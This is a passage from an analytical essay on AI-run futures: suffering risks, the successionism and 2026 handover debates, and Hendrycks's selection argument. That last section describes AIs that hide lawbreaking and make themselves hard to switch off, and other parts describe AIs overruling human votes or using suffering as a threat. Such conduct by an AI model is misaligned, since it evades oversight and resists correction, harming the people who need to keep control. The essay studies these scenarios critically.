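An AI that ran a galaxy would need workers, such as robots to build on unfamiliar planets and software agents to do research. Sotala and Gloor point out that pain guides behaviour, and that since it evolved, it may be the simplest way to do so. An AI might give its workers something like pain for the same reason. An AI with no equals might also lack the empathy that humans evolved by cooperating, and then it would have no reason to avoid designs that caused its workers pain.

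The workers might not get much pleasure in return. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, who suggests that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running away when afraid. Joy, in her account, leads animals to play and explore, which builds skills and friendships they can use later. An AI that supplied its workers with everything they needed might still want them to avoid danger but have little use for play.

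This mechanism assumes that fairly ordinary working systems can suffer. If any program that detects damage and tries to avoid it feels pain, suffering workers could be everywhere. If suffering requires a special kind of self-model, they would be rarer, and an indifferent AI might never build any. The mechanism also assumes that painful designs use the fewest resources. The philosopher David Pearce has argued that minds could run on "gradients of bliss", feeling better or worse but never bad.

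Brian Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, gives a further reason to expect fewer victims. Robots that set up factories on new planets might well feel something like stress and fear. But once a paperclip factory is running, simple machines could repeat fixed steps, with few accidents and no hunger or predators. Most of the work in such a civilisation might be too monotonous to need conscious minds.

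### Simulations run for information

An AI might also want to know how people behave under pressure, or how often intelligent life evolves. It could find out by simulating people, or whole histories of life on a planet, and then delete the simulations. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of conscious simulations "mind crime". A faithful simulation of evolution would repeat all the starvation and disease that wild animals have gone through.

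This argument assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a creature would feel what the original would have felt, and that the AI would need that much detail. Tomasik thinks it might, because there may be no shortcut for predicting something as complicated as a brain or an ecosystem. But he also doubts that a computer smaller than a planet could reproduce the planet's physics exactly, so an AI would have to simplify most of what it modelled. If it represented a herd of deer as a single number, for example, the model would contain no individual deer that could feel fear. The AI might still simulate individual brains closely where it most wanted to predict their behaviour, and those simulations would be the most likely to suffer.

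### Threats between powerful agents

An AI in conflict with somebody who cares about suffering could create suffering minds, or threaten to, in order to get its way. Such threats could spoil bargaining over a good future. This route to suffering requires the weakest assumption about which systems can suffer, namely that at least one kind of digital mind can. Workers and simulations would suffer only if the designs that happen to be useful can also suffer, whereas an extortionist would choose a design because it can suffer.

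But an AI that rules alone and meets no other civilisation has nobody to threaten, and one whose threats always work never has to carry them out. Concern for suffering can also make an agent a target for threats. Sotala and Gloor discuss giving an AI a modest fallback goal in case its main goal fails a safety check. They warn that if that fallback goal were reducing suffering, rival AIs would have a reason to create suffering to coerce the AI.

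These differences affect how bad the future might be. Greenblatt points out that agents produce far more happiness when they try to, and the same should hold for suffering. By total utilitarian standards, then, an AI that caused pain only as a by-product might leave the universe slightly worse than empty, while one that carried out threats could leave it far worse.

Sotala and Gloor describe a reason for optimism offered by the researcher Carl Shulman. If the most intense pleasure and the most intense suffering take the same energy to produce, a civilisation with even slightly more benevolence than malice will produce more of the pleasure, and that could outweigh everything else. This is reassuring about a society with many different members, but not about a single indifferent AI, which would produce no intense pleasure on purpose and would let nobody else do so.

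### Why human rule might not mean less suffering

Anyone who mainly wants to prevent suffering should arguably want people in charge, since people have compassion and a paperclip maximiser has none. Sotala and Gloor cite Ben West's argument that people who tolerate cruelty are generally "not evil, just lazy". They keep animals in factory farms because that is the cheapest way to make meat, and might stop if growing it from cells became cheaper.

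But people also want things that an indifferent AI would not. Some want criminals to suffer, and advanced technology could keep a prisoner alive and in torment indefinitely. Some might enjoy game worlds full of conscious characters who exist to be killed. Sotala and Gloor think that if the makers of the first superintelligence gave every living person a galaxy with no rules for its use, some owners would almost certainly use theirs for widespread cruelty.

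Suffering among sentient AI workers is a less dramatic danger, but probably a more likely one. Bradley and Saad argue that if people create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard both to keep those AIs from threatening humanity and to avoid mistreating them. People might stay in control by mistreating the workers. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* adds that AIs that follow present values could make today's neglect of suffering permanent.

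An AI with benevolent values could still have reason to cause suffering. Bostrom once estimated that 10¹⁴ potential lives are lost for each second of delay in settling space. Sotala and Gloor note that a superintelligence trying to maximise happiness, if it took this figure literally, might send out robots that suffered because designing painless ones would take longer.

Tomasik, who gives priority to preventing suffering, tried to compare a "rogue" AI with a "human-inspired" one by scoring each source of suffering in arbitrary units. He calls the scores made up. The totals below are simple sums of these scores.

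| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering workers and subprocesses | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Bizarre or extreme projects | −10 | no separate figure |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | none | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | none | −15 |
| Wild nature, real and simulated | none | −3.2 |
| Making the universe larger or longer-lasting, if physics allows | −100 | −70 |
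| Undiscovered ways to reduce suffering | none | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228 |

Tomasik gives the human-inspired AI a better score for experiments because it has empathy. It does worse on workers, partly because human values are more varied than paperclip production and need continual computing. Its largest entry comes from the simulations people create, not from cruelty. Tomasik expects most of these simulations to contain no intense suffering, but there might be so many that the exceptions add up.

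The totals are too close to support a ranking. Changing the human-inspired AI's −100 to −80 would put it ahead by about 2. Tomasik also considers a rogue AI whose goal is to minimise something, such as cancer. This AI might try to shrink the universe, which would change its −100 to perhaps +50 and bring its total to −60. The comparison shows that compassion is only one of several differences between the two futures, and that a person focused on suffering can't assume human rule is safer. But the table doesn't count happiness, so it can't show that both futures would be worse than nothing on other moral views. A total utilitarian would add an entry for happiness, which would probably be much larger for the human-inspired AI.

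### Near misses

Arguments from the fragility of value usually conclude that an AI with slightly wrong values would create nothing of value. Some writers fear a worse outcome, a "near miss", in which developers get an AI's values almost right and the remaining error produces suffering that an AI with completely alien values would have no reason to create.

Tomasik gives two examples in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. In one, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and it creates vast numbers of beings with depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. A paperclip maximiser would never make this mistake, because it isn't trying to create happy creatures. In the other, an AI has a perfect formula for what humanity values, but an error reverses the formula's sign. The AI then uses all its skill to try to minimise everything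 people care about.

To put numbers on the second example, suppose the future would by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible, and call that amount 1 unit. Giving an AI a concern for suffering can prevent at most 1 unit. If a sign error makes the AI create as much suffering as it can, the result is a million units. With a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an error, the expected harm is 10 units, ten times the greatest possible benefit. Tomasik calls this reasoning simplistic. He suspects that wider concern for suffering does good, but he is less sure about writing that concern into an AI's goals.

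The risk from the sign error is hard to judge. An AI whose values are spread across billions of learned numbers has no single sign to reverse. Developers could accidentally reverse the score they use in training, but they would probably notice that the AI was doing the opposite of what they wanted long before it became powerful. Yudkowsky has proposed never giving an AI a complete representation of human values, so that even with a reversed goal it would not pursue anything worse than death. That would be difficult with systems that learn from human writing, which describes in detail what people dread.

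The milder example is more believable, and Sotala and Gloor offer a version that doesn't depend on a coding error. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "lascivious" dreams. If an AI learned human values from the historical record and gave such ideas too much weight, it might rank them above preventing pain.

Tomasik describes near-miss risk as a curve. The risk would be close to zero with no alignment research, because AIs would have goals nothing like human ones, and zero with perfect research. It peaks somewhere in between, so more research could raise or lower it, depending on where we are now. But the curve leaves out every other source of suffering, and Tomasik doesn't think it obvious that near misses are worse overall than complete misses. An AI with garbled human values might still avoid the worst agonies, whereas a paperclip maximiser's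 values wouldn't stop it from including them in its simulations. If people kept control of a slightly wrong AI, they could also notice and correct the problem.

### If somebody else would have settled the same space

An AI that caused no suffering could still make the universe worse by taking up room that aliens would have used well. Forethought's allowance for aliens already relied on this argument. It implies that an AI that expands but creates nothing of value is worse than human extinction alone, by an amount that depends on how much of that room aliens would have used and how well.

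The researcher Lukas Finnveden put numbers on this argument in a reply to the forum post *Alien colonization of Earth's impact*. He estimated that other civilisations would eventually take about 70 per cent of the space that humans would have settled. If they used it as well as humans would, human extinction would lose only the value of the remaining 30 per cent, while an AI that took all the space and did nothing of value with it would lose the whole amount. Preventing that AI would then be about three times as valuable as preventing extinction. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. It counts a good human future as 1 and the AI's future as 0, and the numbers in every row except the top one are invented.

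| Share that others would take | Value of their use, with human use as 1 | Value left after human extinction | Preventing the AI, compared with preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 0.70 | 3.3 times as valuable |
| 70% | 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.5 times |
| 10% | 1 | 0.10 | 1.1 times |
| 70% | −0.5 | −0.35 | 0.7 times |

*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* names the two main assumptions. The "Civ-Saturation Hypothesis" is that spacefaring civilisations will claim most resources whether or not humanity becomes one. The "Civ-Similarity Hypothesis" is that they would produce about as much value as humans would.

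The claim about numbers holds only if other civilisations are close enough to reach this region one day but did not arise so early that they are already here. Nobody has observed any. Finnveden's estimate relies on anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that we exist. One form of it favours theories on which there are more observers like us, and therefore more civilisations. People who reject that method may arrive at a much lower share. The argument also holds only if the AI expands and keeps whatever it settles first, since an AI that broke down after wiping out humanity would not block other civilisations.

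The claim about value is at least as uncertain. The forum post suggests that aliens would probably value things like fun and learning, because these helped humans survive and might help other species too. Soares expects humanity's present approach to AI to lead to a far worse future than a random alien species would create. But in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, he also thinks it plausible that the aliens would do far worse than humans. Aliens might also lose control of their own AIs. If half of all alien civilisations gave way to worthless machines, the expected value of alien settlement would halve.

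*Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI* uses the argument to give more priority to stopping such an AI from spreading. One reader pointed out that this approach assumes the aliens would do more or less fine. If they would do more harm than good, as in the bottom row of the table, the conclusion reverses, because an AI that filled space with unfeeling objects would keep them out. Someone who expects most spacefaring civilisations to contain more suffering than they could ever justify might therefore prefer a galaxy full of paperclips to an empty one that others could still settle.

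## Whether human survival, consent and self-government matter in themselves

Adding up happiness and suffering leaves out some of what people mind most about an AI-run future, such as who would have to die for it and whether they consented. Most people would object if AIs killed everyone and then lived very good lives themselves. Many would also object if AIs took excellent care of everyone but never again let them decide anything important. A few people in the AI industry have said they could accept the first outcome, and rather more could accept the second.

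### People who welcome a successor

Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" during an argument. According to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, the argument began when Page predicted that people would merge with intelligent machines, that many kinds of intelligence would then compete for resources, and that the best would win. Musk answered that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Page insisted that his utopia was worth pursuing.

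Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), has asked in a talk whether it would be "so bad" if AIs killed us all. He says that humans succeeded earlier forms of life and that it is arrogant to think our form should last forever. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) quotes him saying, more conditionally, that if people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, their extinction would be OK. He also thinks that AIs will inevitably succeed us, and that we should prepare for this and not fear it.

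Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research firm Emerj, writes of a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. Musk has moved some way toward Page. In autumn 2026, in a remark quoted by Teslo, he called the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and is not needed after that. Musk sounds more resigned than eager, since he had said in 2025 that AI was coming whether or not he took part, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

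Sutton's appeal to history is weak. Earlier species did give way to ours, but the Neanderthals had no reason to welcome it. If succession is inevitable, we should prepare for it, as we do for floods, but that wouldn't make it good. Page's version has a different problem, because the intelligence that wins a competition for resources might be the best only at competing. Faggella at least makes his approval depend on what the successor is like. But even if the successor were worthy, with good values and a wonderful life ahead of it, people might still have reasons to refuse to be replaced.

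### The people alive today

One reason is that a violent succession would kill everybody. In a 2006 passage that *If Anyone Builds It* reprints, Yudkowsky complained that people who would never hurt a child hear about human extinction and say that maybe our species doesn't deserve to survive. Extinction includes the death of every child and everyone they love, but they discuss it calmly because they are reacting to an abstract description.

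Under total utilitarianism, these deaths count, but other things can outweigh them. Suppose that killing everyone would deprive eight billion people of 40 years each, or 320 billion years of life in total, and that a civilisation of happy AIs would enjoy 10²⁰ years. An act that killed everyone and raised the chance of that civilisation by one in a hundred million would then gain a trillion years on average, about three times as many as were lost. The figures are invented, but almost any figures would give the same result with a future this large.

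Scott Alexander objects to a violent successor because killing people violates their rights. That objection applies here too, however good the AIs' values are. A utilitarian can also support a strict rule against killing, because people who kill for the greater good have usually been mistaken about it. But this argument depends on doubting the killers' judgement, so it would be weaker if a superintelligence's judgement were known to be excellent.

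The objection counts against an AI takeover that kills people and against gambling with their lives, but not against a handover in which everyone lives to 150 or against Shiller's proposal for a gradual, voluntary replacement.

### Favouring one's own kind

A person might object to Shiller's proposal simply because it would be the end of *us*. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Dan Hendrycks defends that reaction against the impartiality of total utilitarians. If AIs could get far more pleasure than people do from each unit of electricity, he argues, utilitarianism would give them everything, even if people went without. Philosophers call such a being a "utility monster", and usually bring it up as an objection to utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom renamed it a "super-beneficiary" and described a compromise in which AIs of this kind get 99.99 per cent of resources and people get the other 0.01 per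 cent. Hendrycks says that this leaves humans in a terrarium. (It could be a roomy one, since 0.01 per cent of the 20 billion galaxies within reach is two million galaxies.)

Hendrycks is more persuasive about risk. Nobody controls AI well enough to guarantee people their 0.01 per cent, so someone who cares most about a vast population of happy AIs might accept some chance of human extinction to get it. Hendrycks imagines the public voting to keep humans in charge of every part of society. Utilitarians at an AI company might see the vote as a disastrous lock-in and release AIs capable of overruling it. He therefore calls utilitarianism an insider threat and suggests that the US government should eventually block its influence within AI companies.

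He instead recommends "Eigenism", the theory that people should care more about others the more closely connected they are to them. A parent may care more for their own child than for a stranger's, and humans may care more for humans than for AIs.

Some effective altruists have replied to Hendrycks. Their movement tries to do as much good as possible and includes many utilitarians. One reply, which Barnett would dispute, is that anyone who wants happy AIs still has to solve alignment first, and could surely do so without wiping out humanity. Utilitarians may also doubt that AIs can be happy at all, or suspect their lives would be miserable.

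Another reply is that Hendrycks assumes what he ought to show. He treats impartiality as refuted because it leads to a conclusion that he and most other people dislike. But impartiality also implied that slave owners should free their slaves, and their dislike of that conclusion didn't refute impartiality.

The charge is partly fair. Philosophers often reject a theory because it gives an appalling answer in some case, and that isn't circular if the judgement about the case is more secure than the theory. But here people are judging a case in which they stand to lose, and such judgements have often been wrong, as the slave owner's example shows. Hendrycks therefore needs a reason to think that favouring humans over AIs is like favouring one's children and unlike favouring one's race. He denies that Eigenism supports racism, but its critics ask why feeling closer to people of one's own sex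 or nation wouldn't justify putting them first.

Eigenism may also fail to protect humanity in the case he worries about. Suppose 10²⁰ AIs could replace ten billion people and have equally good lives. If each AI counts for only a millionth as much as a person, the AIs together still count ten thousand times as much as the people. For the two sides to be equal, each AI would have to count for one ten-billionth of a person, which is hardly different from not counting. A theory could instead cap how much all strangers matter together. That would prevent any number of AIs from outweighing humans, but it would also prevent any number of strangers in danger from outweighing one's own family. According to one critic, the paper that sets out Eigenism gives a family dog about three-quarters of the weight of all strangers from other cultures combined.

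A simpler kind of partiality permits people to keep what they love without calculating its value against the alternatives. Most people think that a parent may refuse to give up their child even if a stranger offers to replace the child with five happier ones. This permission has limits, since the same parent may not kill another child to get an organ for their own. Applied to AI, it would allow humanity to refuse to be replaced, but it would not excuse cruelty to AIs that already exist.

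This reason does not depend on thinking that the AIs are bad, but it shows less than it seems to about which future is better. A father who rescues his own daughter from a fire instead of another girl needn't believe that his daughter's death would have been a greater loss to the world. Similarly, people could be right to resist an AI successor without having grounds to say that its civilisation would be worse than theirs. The AIs might also be right to prefer their own kind.

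### Replacement under another name

Émile Torres, a longtime critic of these movements, thinks the argument over AI successors hides a wider agreement that our biological species should be replaced. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) objects that the word "successionism" covers only people who want newly built AIs to displace us. According to Torres, many more people in Silicon Valley want posthuman versions of themselves to take over, and hope to get there by merging with machines or copying their minds into computers. Torres considers both outcomes forms of human extinction and thinks the two camps disagree only about which form it should take.

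Torres recognises that some people hold a "coexistence view", on which posthumans arrive and ordinary humans stay, but finds it implausible because humans would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources the posthumans wanted. This is a prediction, not a description of what people who hold the view want. One of Torres's examples is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has written that digital copies of human minds might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations". Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out.

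The prediction could still be right, and anyone who wants the first step ought to explain how they would prevent the second. But different objections apply to the different ways humanity might be replaced or step aside.

| What happens | Kills people now alive? | Ends the human line? | Takes the last word from people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs kill everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People choose to have fewer and fewer children, and AIs inherit the world | No | Yes | Eventually |
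| Everyone chooses to become a digital mind | Only if the copy is a different person | Not if digital people count as human descendants | No |
| People live on under AI rule | No | No | Yes |

Torres is right that "successionism" is too narrow to cover everyone who expects *Homo sapiens* to disappear. But someone who objects to being killed, or to losing control, can consistently accept the third row and reject the first. Only someone who cares about biological humanity as such has to treat the two rows alike.

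### The handover dispute

The bottom row of the table was the subject of a public dispute in autumn 2026. In October, Scott Alexander published the essay *Against Against Handover*. According to the summary in *AI*, a newsletter article on the dispute (Parekh 2026), Alexander distinguishes "handoverism" from successionism, the view that AIs should rule even if they trample on human interests. Handoverism, which Alexander finds plausible, still puts human interests first but holds that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests best. On this view, government is a service, like surgery, and people should want it done by whoever does it best.

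He describes five versions, including "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and, last, "God". If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would let it choose its own direction and humanity's. He suggests simply prompting it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

Teslo replied in November that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or how most of humanity would have agreed to it. Teslo also doubts that people could establish that an AI was benevolent, and asks how they would remain useful to one another once machines did all the work. Some of the support for handover comes from resignation. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that handover was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence existed, and that it was much better than everybody dying.

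Jack Despain Zhou, who was about to become a father, objected more fiercely in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026), writing, "I do not consent." He argues that every person and every group is a coalition of wills competing for control, and that no settlement could satisfy them all. A permanent settlement would therefore create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. If so, no AI could be aligned with humanity as a whole, because humanity has no single will.

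That is a good argument against an AI that tried to give everybody what they wanted, but less clearly a good one against an AI that settled disputes fairly, as good courts do among people who want incompatible things. Zhou could answer that people can change their courts, and that the losers in one generation have often won in the next.

On 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees agree among themselves that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. It also described an old company slide whose vision for a better world was a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing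 human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He likened AI control to autocracy, which he said would not be justified even if it made decisions more efficiently. According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it do a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

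People have read his earlier remarks both as supporting his denial and as contradicting it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) reports the denial alongside his 2024 prediction that AI systems "will be the leaders" and will order humans around. In Mills's longer account, he was talking about research laboratories, where an AI might direct the students that a professor directs now. An essay he wrote in 2024 is harder to reconcile with the denial. It suggests that in one possible future economy, AIs might distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans. But he has also said that there will be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

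Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) that the denial matches Amodei's other public statements, and doubts that the 2023 slide ever went through full corporate approval. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The public record indicates that Amodei would let AI make a great many particular decisions but leave the final say to people. It doesn't settle whether he thinks that arrangement would last.

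His rivals say much the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta, wrote that we should not be okay with one. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Since nobody running these companies publicly defends handover, the practical disagreement is about how many decisions people can delegate to AI before their final say has little effect.

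### Who would have to agree

Zhou's "I do not consent" raises the awkward question of how humanity could agree to a handover. People can consent for themselves to an operation, or to letting an AI manage their savings. But the direction of civilisation belongs to everyone, so anyone who hands it over also takes it from everyone else. Even if 99 per cent of eight billion people said yes, 80 million would have said no.

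Democracies often overrule minorities. This is acceptable partly because the losers can argue their case and try again at the next election. A handover meant to be permanent would take that chance away and bind people not yet born. A majority vote is therefore a weaker justification for giving up control forever than for raising a tax. A vote that people could later repeal would be easier to justify, but an arrangement they could repeal at will wouldn't count as a handover under the definition used here.

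A supporter might say that people *would* agree if they understood the issue. This idea has a long history in AI safety. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Zhou denies that anyone has such a volition. Even if people do have one, predicting that someone would agree is not the same as getting their agreement. A doctor who correctly predicts that a conscious patient would accept an operation still has to ask for the patient's consent.

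The other side can point out that nobody consented to the present arrangement either. People are born into states they did not choose, and a few companies are building superintelligence without asking anyone. So a lack of consent can't by itself show that AI rule is worse than human rule. It is an objection to anyone who makes a large and lasting change without asking, whether that is an AI that takes over, a company that hands over power on everybody's behalf, or a dictator. The objection applies even when the change is for the better, although good intentions would make people more likely to agree.

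### Being ruled well

Some of the usual arguments for self-government depend on doubt about the ruler. One is that people generally know their own needs better than a distant ruler does, and another is that they need a peaceful way to remove bad rulers. Both would fail if people were rightly certain that an AI was benevolent and far wiser than any parliament, because it would understand their needs better than they did and nobody would have cause to remove it. In any real handover, though, there would be plenty of doubt.

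Supporters of handover often cite self-driving cars, and that case also looks stronger on this supposition. Once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers, it makes sense to drive less, but the passenger still chooses where to go. An AI that governed would also choose the destination, and there may be no fact about which destination is best that it could know better than humans do.

Even if there were, people might have reason to want to choose for themselves. A colony can want independence from an empire that runs its hospitals better than the colony could. Zhou describes a friend who asked Claude to improve a computer-assisted speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, an attempt to finish the game as fast as possible. The friend had never run the game, and a couple of days later he had a world record. The record was real, but he had little to be proud of. Citizens of a perfectly governed world might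 likewise feel little pride in its peace and justice.

Musk predicts that people will live "like pet Labradors," which would mean another loss, that of independence. A Labrador may be happier than its owner, but it lives well because the owner chooses to look after it. Some people would find this dependence degrading even if they were sure the owner would always treat them well.

The hardest objection to answer is that most people have very little power to lose. A voter in a large democracy is one of many millions, and people under a dictator have no vote. If an AI replaced a tyrant, the tyrant's subjects would lose no power and might gain a lot. The value of self-government is therefore a reason against an AI-run future only if people would otherwise have some self-government. *Suicidal Compassion* mentions an argument by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, that a takeover by a human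 might be worse than one by AI, and notes that he is comparing AI control with rule by one human, not with democracy.

In a democracy each person has a tiny share of power, but it is equal to everyone else's, and millions of people using their shares together have abolished slavery and won women the vote. Under AI rule people could still ask for such reforms, but could not carry them out against the ruler's will. Reasonable people will differ on how much that matters compared with health or safety. Amodei says we should "never" trade self-determination for efficiency or security, though he also told *The New York Times* in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. These two positions are consistent only if people can hand life-critical decisions to AI without giving up self-determination.

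A good AI might decline to run the future. Zhou hopes that an AI given control of humanity's future would remember people's objections and hand control back. If self-government matters, an AI with good values would want people to have it, so Alexander's godlike AI might leave most decisions to them, though they would still be making those decisions with its permission. This could satisfy someone who mainly wants people to run their own affairs, but not someone who thinks freedom means having no master, however good the master's values are.

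### What it would take to keep the last word

People might get most of the benefits of AI government without giving up control if they asked AI for advice and then voted on it. Self-government would then leave them worse off only when they rejected good advice. But voters have to understand something about the choice. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People who approved whatever the AI recommended because they couldn't follow the reasons would have only formal control.

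Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to handover he has seen is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI. He discusses a plan by the researcher Boaz Barak for people to keep control by monitoring AIs closely and keeping aligned AIs ahead of misaligned ones. Barak expects this to fail at the present pace of AI progress. The plan would need a cap on that pace, and he doesn't know a good way to set one. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" adds that handover is easy to oppose in principle, but that organisations with all sorts of goals have done better by giving more of themselves over to the machines.

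Mowshowitz would like somebody to prove him wrong with a better plan. If nobody does, people who value self-government for its own sake will have to weigh it against everything superintelligence could provide, including cures for diseases that will otherwise kill many people now alive. Altman has said that a cure for cancer in exchange for all human "agency and control" is "a terrible sales pitch", though some people with cancer might accept it.

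## What models of competition and selection predict

If people lose control gradually, in the way Levine describes, the future will depend less on any one AI's goals than on which agents and institutions grow fastest. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls this an "evolutionary future", one in which competition leads the world somewhere almost nobody would have chosen.

Assadi's historical example is farming. Early farmers ate worse and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died out or took up farming themselves. Nobody chose this outcome, but without it there would have been no cities or modern medicine. A future that nobody chose need not be bad, and Assadi leaves open how good it would be.

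### A rich society with nobody in it

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) gives reasons to fear that such a process would end badly. He argues that evolution's path from microbes to minds does not show that it will keep producing better things, because survivors would see a record of success even if success were rare. If life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arose, all observers would still live on one of the others.

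His main scenario begins with people who copy their minds into computers:

1. Some of these minds make many more copies of themselves. A copy needs no childhood, so the population could double in days.
2. No economy can grow that fast, so average income falls until it barely covers the cost of staying in existence.
3. To remain competitive, minds start buying in skills. They hire one specialised module to do their accounts, another to handle language, and eventually one to run their personal lives.
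4. Minds that insist on doing everything themselves are like people who knit their own cardigans. They are less efficient, and over time the others outcompete them.
5. What remains is an economy of specialised modules, and perhaps none of them is conscious.

Such an economy could be far more complex than a human brain and still, like Christiano's automated PepsiCo, contain nobody whose life went well. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called it a Disneyland without children. He considers it a catastrophe because the machines couldn't enjoy the wealth, and doesn't object to machines replacing biological life as such.

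In a milder scenario the workers stay conscious, but those who spread fastest do only drab, repetitive work. Friendship, jokes and music disappear because they no longer give a competitive advantage.

People today spend a great deal of time on things that don't help them reproduce. Bostrom attributes this apparent counterexample to the unusual period we live in, with instincts that evolved before contraception. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank he could find, and hardly anyone does. If technology stood still for long enough, selection would produce people who did.

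A better objection is that dancing and joking have long been useful as displays of health and wit, and might remain so. Bostrom can't rule this out, but he thinks future minds might have more efficient ways to prove their quality, such as letting an auditor inspect them. Lenders, for example, already prefer bank statements to expensive watches as evidence of wealth. Some displays are also worthless in themselves, such as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth.

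Bostrom does not predict this scenario, and says there is no strong reason for or against treating it as the default. The last step is the least certain. He concedes that bundles of abilities about the size of a human mind might be the most efficient. If intelligent work brings consciousness with it, competition would leave the workers conscious, though not necessarily happy.

### How a small advantage adds up

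A population can lose a competition by dying out as others take its resources. It can also lose while surviving, and even growing, if its share of resources falls toward zero. Bostrom counts this as a disaster too, because the winners consume resources that the losers would have put to better use.

Suppose two populations start with equal resources. The savers reinvest everything and grow by 10 per cent a year. The spenders spend a tenth of their growth on things they value for their own sake, and grow by 9 per cent.

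| Years | Savers, compared with the start | Spenders, compared with the start | Spenders' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 13,781 times | 5,529 times | 28.6% |
| 500 | 5.0 × 10²⁰ times | 5.2 × 10¹⁸ times | 1.0% |

After *t* years the savers have (1.10/1.09)ᵗ times as much as the spenders, which is about 2.5 times after one century and 96 times after five. The spenders are richer than ever, so someone who cares only about how they fare might see no problem. A total utilitarian would see that after five centuries 99 per cent of all resources belong to the savers, who in this example do nothing worthwhile with them. Robin Hanson argues similarly in *On Evolved Values* that people may decide to be content with their current values, but must then accept that tendencies like theirs will make up a declining share of future behaviour.

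Lack of room would eventually stop the process. By year 500 the savers would have multiplied by a factor more than a billion times the number of stars in the Milky Way. Even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light could not gain territory exponentially. If growth ended after a century and nobody stole anything, the spenders would keep 28.6 per cent.

A tax could also stop it. If the savers gave a twentieth of their growth to the spenders, both would grow by 9.5 per cent a year and stay equal. Bostrom favours a similar policy of taxing mindless production and subsidising worthwhile lives. He prefers it to a ban because mindless production could be useful to everyone.

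But somebody may avoid the tax. If a second country starts as large as the savers and spenders combined, has no spenders and grows by 10 per cent, the country with the tax has only about 9 per cent of the total after 500 years. Selection has moved from populations to countries. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. He warns that it could also become a permanent, global tyranny.

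A takeover by one AI would therefore end the competition. The future would then depend on that AI's goals. Models of selection would predict little about it because they apply to a world with many AIs and nobody in charge.

### Selection among AIs

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, thinks we are heading for such a world. Selection requires only that individuals differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AIs meet all three conditions. Companies adapt them to different jobs, developers build new models from old ones, and successful designs get copied. AIs could also evolve very fast, perhaps producing several generations within minutes.

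Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish AIs, by which he means AIs that behave in ways that spread them at the expense of others, whatever they intend. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its AI not to get *caught* breaking the law. The rival's AI can do everything the first AI can and a few things more, so it will tend to make more money, and other companies will copy it. AIs that make themselves hard to switch off will also tend to last. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build smarter AIs that they understand less well.

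He expects powerful AIs to stop cooperating with people who have little to offer them, and he doubts that other evolutionary sources of kindness would help. Animals look after their relatives, but AIs are not related to us. Groups whose members cooperate often outcompete groups whose members don't, but a group of AIs might do better without humans.

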